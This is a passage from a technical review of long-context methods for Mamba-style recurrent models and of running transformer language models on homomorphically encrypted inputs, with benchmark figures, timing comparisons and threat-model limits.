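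That test is the only comparison with DeciMamba, and it covers only the selection rule. Ye and colleagues compared LAMB with LongMamba on benchmarks. On RULER, a set of synthetic tasks, a plain 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 scored 0.27% with 16,000-token inputs. LongMamba raised this to 10.82% and LAMB to 33.96%. On HELMET, a more practical benchmark, the scores at 32,000 tokens were 1.60 for the plain model, 6.20 with LongMamba and 7.82 with LAMB.

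LAMB's RULER result depends on averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens as well as on the better selection rule. The averaging preserves the text around an important word, and without it LAMB's score fell to 4.52%, below LongMamba's. Choosing tokens by attention therefore seems to work only if the model also keeps the text around them.

### When the state is full

The 2025 paper on overflow identified a limit that depends on the number of facts in the input, not its length. Ben-Kish and colleagues gave Falcon-Mamba, a seven-billion-parameter model, lists of paired items to remember, always padded to 1,200 tokens. With few pairs, it recalled slightly more than 80%. As the number rose towards 160, accuracy fell sharply until the model remembered only a few. The length never changed and was well within the model's training range, so the number of facts had to be the cause. Koren and colleagues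 later worked out the theory of this limit.

Their remedy, OPRM, requires no retraining:

1. Split the long text into chunks of equal size and attach the instructions and the question to each.
2. Process all the chunks separately, each with its own fresh state.
3. Discard any chunk for which the model replies that the answer isn't there.
4. Choose the chunk for which the model is most certain of the first word of its answer, and continue from that chunk's state alone.

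On LongBench, a collection of 16 long-text tasks, OPRM raised the overall score of Falcon3-Mamba by 14%, Falcon-Mamba by 28%, RecurrentGemma by 50% and RWKV6-Finch by 51%. It also did better overall than the methods that drop tokens. On a version of LongBench, the average score of a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba trained on 2,000-token inputs rose from 9.35 to 15.25 with DeciMamba, 17.33 with LongMamba and 21.22 with OPRM. DeciMamba scored slightly higher than OPRM on that benchmark's synthetic tasks (3.12 against 2.60), where every method scored very low. It also did better than OPRM at retrieval from 60 passages with the 130-million-parameter model, where OPRM reached 60.3%.

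The team also reported that Falcon3-Mamba with OPRM scored 30.8 on LongBench v2, a harder multiple-choice test, which was the best result for a model of its size. The best transformer of similar size scored 30.2. Random guessing would score 25, so neither model did well. The recurrent models did better than the transformers only on texts of 32,000 words or more.

OPRM cannot combine facts from different chunks, yet it improved results even on questions meant to require this. On HotPotQA, whose questions draw on several documents, Falcon-Mamba scored 18.4 on the longest inputs when given the full text, 27.62 when given one random chunk, and 35.18 when given the chunk OPRM selected. Ben-Kish and colleagues question whether recurrent models use links between distant parts of a text. These scores justify that doubt, at least for the models they tested, although some questions may be answerable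 from a single passage.

### Reducing attention to irrelevant text

OPRM and DeciMamba are applied to an already trained model, while *Differential Mamba* (Schneider, Zimerman and Nachmani, 2025) changes the architecture. It builds on the Differential Transformer, a 2024 design by another group that computes two attention matrices and subtracts a multiple of the second from the first. The idea is that attention to irrelevant tokens appears in both matrices, so the subtraction largely cancels it.

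The direct copy subtracts one S6 layer's output from another's. Schneider and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because S6 outputs have no fixed scale and one can outweigh the other, whereas softmax keeps both attention matrices on the same scale. They also suspect that S6 alone is too simple to replace attention. They therefore added a normalisation step and subtracted the outputs of two whole Mamba blocks, including the convolution and gate, since earlier work had shown that the full block also acts as a form of attention. To avoid doubling the computation, they ran both blocks in one pass and skipped the usual expansion in the number of channels.

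It is unclear whether the direct copy did worse than ordinary Mamba. According to the paper's text it did, but in the paper's comparison on the Text8 dataset it did better, with a perplexity of 2.520 against 2.577. The full-block version improved this to 2.508, and to 2.493 with normalisation.

To test retrieval, the team replaced the last 12 layers of a pretrained 370-million-parameter Mamba with Diff-Mamba layers and compared the two models on five tasks from BABILong, which hides relevant facts in long passages. After both models had trained on examples of up to 1,000 tokens, Diff-Mamba consistently scored higher, with up to 2.11 times Mamba's score. Without that training, it scored up to 3.5 times as high on long inputs but did not beat Mamba on every short one. These ratios don't show how reliable retrieval became, because a ratio can be large even when both scores are low.

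In a larger experiment, the team trained 370-million-parameter models from scratch on 50 billion tokens. The best design alternated ordinary Mamba layers with differential ones and lowered perplexity on PG-19 from 28.06 to 26.62. Its prediction error stayed nearly flat as the context grew, while ordinary Mamba's rose.

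## Running language models on encrypted data

Zimerman's papers with IBM colleagues deal with a different constraint on architecture. The server that runs the model must not be able to read the input. The user encrypts a query, such as a question about a medical record, before sending it. The server runs the model on the encrypted numbers and returns an answer that only the user has the key to decrypt.

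### What the encryption allows

The papers use CKKS, a homomorphic encryption scheme from 2017 that packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted block, called a ciphertext. If the server adds or multiplies two ciphertexts, the user later decrypts the sum or product of the original numbers, with a tiny error. The server can also shift numbers to new positions within a ciphertext, but it has no other basic operations. Any calculation built from additions and multiplications is a polynomial, so the server can only run a polynomial model.

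Most of a transformer's work is matrix multiplication, which already has this form, but softmax needs exponentials and a division. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to keep training stable, divides by a standard deviation, so it also needs a square root. Activation functions are also a problem. ReLU, for example, turns negative numbers into zero, but encryption hides from the server whether a number is negative.

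A polynomial can approximate each of these functions over a limited range. For division, the later IBM papers use a method that Robert Goldschmidt described in 1964:

1/x ≈ (1 + (1 − x)) × (1 + (1 − x)²) × (1 + (1 − x)⁴) × …

For x = 0.5, the three factors shown give 1.99, close to the right answer of 2. For x = 0.01 they give 7.7, but the right answer is 100. More factors would fix this, but they lengthen the chain of multiplications, and the server can do only a few in a row on a ciphertext (nine in the team's first experiments) before it must refresh the ciphertext by bootstrapping. Kanpak and Unat (2026) report in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* that bootstrapping is about a thousand times slower than a multiplication. A model that keeps its numbers in a narrow range therefore runs much faster.

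### The polynomial transformer

In November 2023, Zimerman, Baruch and colleagues (2023), in *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption*, set out a conversion in three steps. They began by replacing softmax with a function that treats each attention score separately:

weight = σ(score) / √L

Here L is the length of the sequence, and σ is ReLU in the language models and GELU, a smoother function, in the image models. Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With ReLU, the weights are 1.15, 0.58 and 0, which no longer sum to one. Dividing by √L partly compensates for this, and without it the language models collapsed early in training. The team trained the modified models from scratch.

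In the image models, they also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which uses fixed constants after training and is therefore already polynomial. Language models failed to train with batch normalisation, so they kept layer normalisation in those.

In the second step, the team trained the model further, with a penalty on the largest values entering each non-polynomial part. Baruch had used such a penalty in a 2023 preprint to make polynomial versions of the image networks ResNet-152 and ConvNeXt. In one transformer, the penalty cut the largest variance entering layer normalisation from 3,300 to 300, and the range of inputs to the activations from 70 to 20. In the last step, the team replaced the remaining non-polynomial functions with polynomials, without further training.

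| Model and measure | Original | New architecture | After range training | Polynomial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers, WikiText-103 perplexity (lower is better) | 18.98 | 19.07 | 19.15 | 19.89 |
| 12 layers, WikiText-103 perplexity | 16.89 | 16.98 | 17.15 | 18.91 |
| Image classifier, CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | 73.4 | 71.1 | 71.0 | 70.8 |

In the language models, more than 80% of the performance loss came from the final substitution, so better polynomials might recover most of it. But conversion erased nearly everything the team had gained by doubling the depth, leaving the 12-layer polynomial model barely better than the ordinary 6-layer one. The image classifier lost only 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, mostly when the architecture changed.

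The 6-layer model, with 53 million parameters, took 305 seconds to process 128 encrypted tokens on an A100 GPU. The ICML version by Zimerman, Baruch and colleagues (2024) has the same perplexities and accuracies but gives 211 seconds for the same model and type of GPU. It also adds a test in which the models sorted 506 encrypted financial news texts into three classes. Their predictions matched those on unencrypted text 99.5% of the time.

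The preprint's claim that this was the first secure inference with transformers under homomorphic encryption is too broad. THE-X, a 2022 system by another group, had already combined the two, but it needed the user's computer to help with the non-polynomial steps. *PUMA* (2023) ran LLaMA-7B, a model over a hundred times larger than Zimerman's, in five minutes. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in their paper on Themis, an open-source system they built for running Llama-3-8B under encryption, explain that PUMA and similar systems need several parties to exchange large amounts of data throughout the computation. The ICML version's claim to the first secure inference with "full transformers" seems right if it means that the server ran the whole model under homomorphic encryption without help.

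### Restoring normalised attention

The element-wise attention did not scale well. When the IBM team later tried to train transformers with 32 layers this way, they failed, possibly because the weights no longer summed to one. Zimerman, Adir and colleagues (2024), in *PowerSoftmax*, brought normalisation back by replacing softmax's exponential with a power:

weight_j = x_j^p / Σ_i x_i^p

The power p is even, usually 4. The weights are again non-negative and sum to one, and large scores again get more than a proportional share: scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.94, 0.06 and 0. But the weights preserve the order of the scores only among positive values, because an even power gives −2 the same weight as 2.

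Division is now the only non-polynomial step. The team made it easier by adding a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero. They also divided by the average of the powers instead of their sum, so the denominator's range doesn't grow with the length of the text. The server needs one division per row of the attention table, or 128 for a 128-token input, while the earlier method needed an activation for each of the table's 16,384 entries.

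In 12-layer models trained from scratch, perplexity was 8.48 with softmax, 8.69 with PowerSoftmax and 9.12 with the earlier attention. The team then converted an existing 1.4-billion-parameter model, Pythia, instead of training one from scratch. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, the set of school science questions, fell only from 61.7% to 60.2%. The largest drop was on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, where accuracy with five examples in the prompt fell from 56.8% to 48.7%.

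These scores come from unencrypted runs. The only Pythia model the team ran fully under encryption had 70 million parameters and took 93 seconds for 128 tokens on one A100. Its top prediction was unchanged in 99 of 100 samples. The team timed only the attention weights for the larger model. With 1,024 tokens, PowerSoftmax took 52 seconds, compared with 662 and 1,372 seconds for two approximations of ordinary softmax. This is strong evidence that PowerSoftmax is faster to compute, but it doesn't show that a billion-parameter model was practical to run.

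### Choosing the next token

A model that generates text must also pick a token from its vocabulary, usually by finding the highest score. Earlier encrypted methods compared scores in pairs, often as a knockout tournament, which takes 15 stages for 32,768 tokens. Each comparison needs a long polynomial. The CutMax algorithm, from *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data*, makes no comparisons. In each round it applies this formula to every score y:

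new y = (1 + (y − mean) / (c × standard deviation))^p

For the scores 1, 2 and 6, with c = 5 and p = 11, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2.16, so the values inside the outer brackets are 0.815, 0.907 and 1.278. Raising them to the 11th power gives about 0.11, 0.34 and 14.8. Dividing each result by their total gives the largest score 97% of the weight.

A real vocabulary takes more rounds, and Avitan and colleagues used four in their encrypted tests. On one H100 GPU, CutMax took 3.4 seconds for Mistral-7B's 32,768 tokens and 4.6 seconds for Qwen2.5's 151,936. It picked the right token for all 100 prompts with each model. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the top score's lead over the second grows in every round, but the proven rate is very slow. If the top two of 32,768 scores are one standard deviation apart, the proof guarantees a hundredfold lead only after 67 rounds.

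The proof and the published algorithm require odd powers, but the encrypted runs used even ones (16, 4, 4 and 6). This matters only if a score lies more than c standard deviations below the mean, because otherwise every value inside the brackets is positive.

Avitan and colleagues claim a speed-up of 24 to 35 times over NEXUS, another group's system that also runs without the user's help. The NEXUS team had reported 2.48 seconds per input for a vocabulary of 30,522 and 5.09 seconds for one of 128,256, averaged over a batch of 32 on four A100s. Avitan and colleagues multiplied these times by 32 to estimate how long one user would wait, which gave 79 and 163 seconds, but NEXUS processes 32 inputs in that time. Per input, the two methods take similar amounts of time, although NEXUS used four older GPUs and different vocabularies. *MOAI* (2026) reports an average of 2.5 seconds for the same step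 with Llama-3-8B's vocabulary of 128,256.

Chatbots usually choose among likely tokens at random instead of always taking the top one. The server can do this by adding random noise to the encrypted scores before running CutMax. With Gumbel noise, a standard choice, each token is chosen with its softmax probability. Nucleus sampling excludes unlikely tokens by keeping only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to, say, 90%. To get a similar effect, Avitan and colleagues used noise that always lies between 0 and 1. In 1,000 draws for each of 100 prompts, this noise never led to a token outside the set, while Gumbel noise did so 9.3% of the time.

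That test doesn't show that the method reproduces nucleus sampling, because it didn't check whether the method could pick every token in the set. With noise between 0 and 1, the method can pick a token only if its score is within 1 of the top score. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 25%, nucleus sampling at 90% includes both, but their scores differ by 1.03, so the method always picks the first.

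### Speed in 2026

Other groups' systems are now far faster than those in the IBM papers. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3-8B on 128 encrypted tokens in 94.5 seconds on one H100 GPU. On one A100 it took 157 seconds, less than the 2024 polynomial transformer needed on the same type of GPU, even though Llama-3-8B is 150 times larger.

| Source | Model | Hardware | Seconds for 128 tokens |
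|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 preprint | 53 million parameters | One A100 | 305 |
| ICML 2024 version | The same | One A100 | 211 |
| *PowerSoftmax* | Pythia, 70 million | One A100 | 93 |
| Fan and colleagues, September 2026 | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 366 |
| You and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 94.5 |
| You and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama-3-8B | Eight H100s | 25.3 |

Fan and colleagues approximate softmax itself instead of replacing it. Their method still needs values to stay within narrow ranges, as the polynomial transformer did, but it achieves this without a penalty in training. Following a method by Park and others, they put a fixed public prefix before the user's text, which prevents some extreme values, and rotate the model's weights to spread out others. The Llama run by You and colleagues also follows Park's design.

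All these times are for processing an input, and generating text takes much longer. *Cachemir* (2026) stores encrypted keys and values between steps, but Kanpak and Unat point out that its tokens come from outside the encrypted computation. Their system uses CutMax to choose each token and feeds it back into the model while the user is offline. Running GPT-2 small on one H100, it took 77 minutes to process a prompt of about 32 tokens and 544 seconds to generate each new token. On a smaller test model, it sometimes chose the second-best token when the top two scores were close.

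In Kanpak and Unat's measurements, bootstrapping takes most of the server's time during generation, at 368 milliseconds each time. Letting the user choose each token, instead of having the server do it with CutMax, would save only 2.2% of the server's time. You and colleagues report a bootstrapping time of 19 milliseconds on an H100 with different encryption settings, so much faster generation looks possible with existing methods.

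### What the method does not protect

The IBM papers assume a "semi-honest" server, which runs the agreed computation but may try to learn from the data it handles. Fan and colleagues make the same assumption and explicitly exclude malicious servers, so their system does not protect against a server that runs a different model or returns a false answer. They also exclude side-channel attacks, which exploit information such as timing.

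The input's length is visible to the server, and PowerSoftmax uses it unencrypted when averaging over the length. Kanpak and Unat's system also reveals how many tokens the user has requested. A known attack on CKKS can recover the secret key if the user passes decrypted results back to the server.

In the 2026 Llama systems, queries are encrypted, but the server holds the model's weights unencrypted. The IBM designs also let a model owner who doesn't trust the server encrypt the weights, though this is slower. Even then, someone could try to copy the model by querying it many times, or to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. Avitan and colleagues note that preventing such attacks requires separate measures, such as differential privacy, which limits what outputs can reveal about any one record. They also acknowledge that encryption makes it harder to filter or audit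 a model's output, since the operator can't read it.
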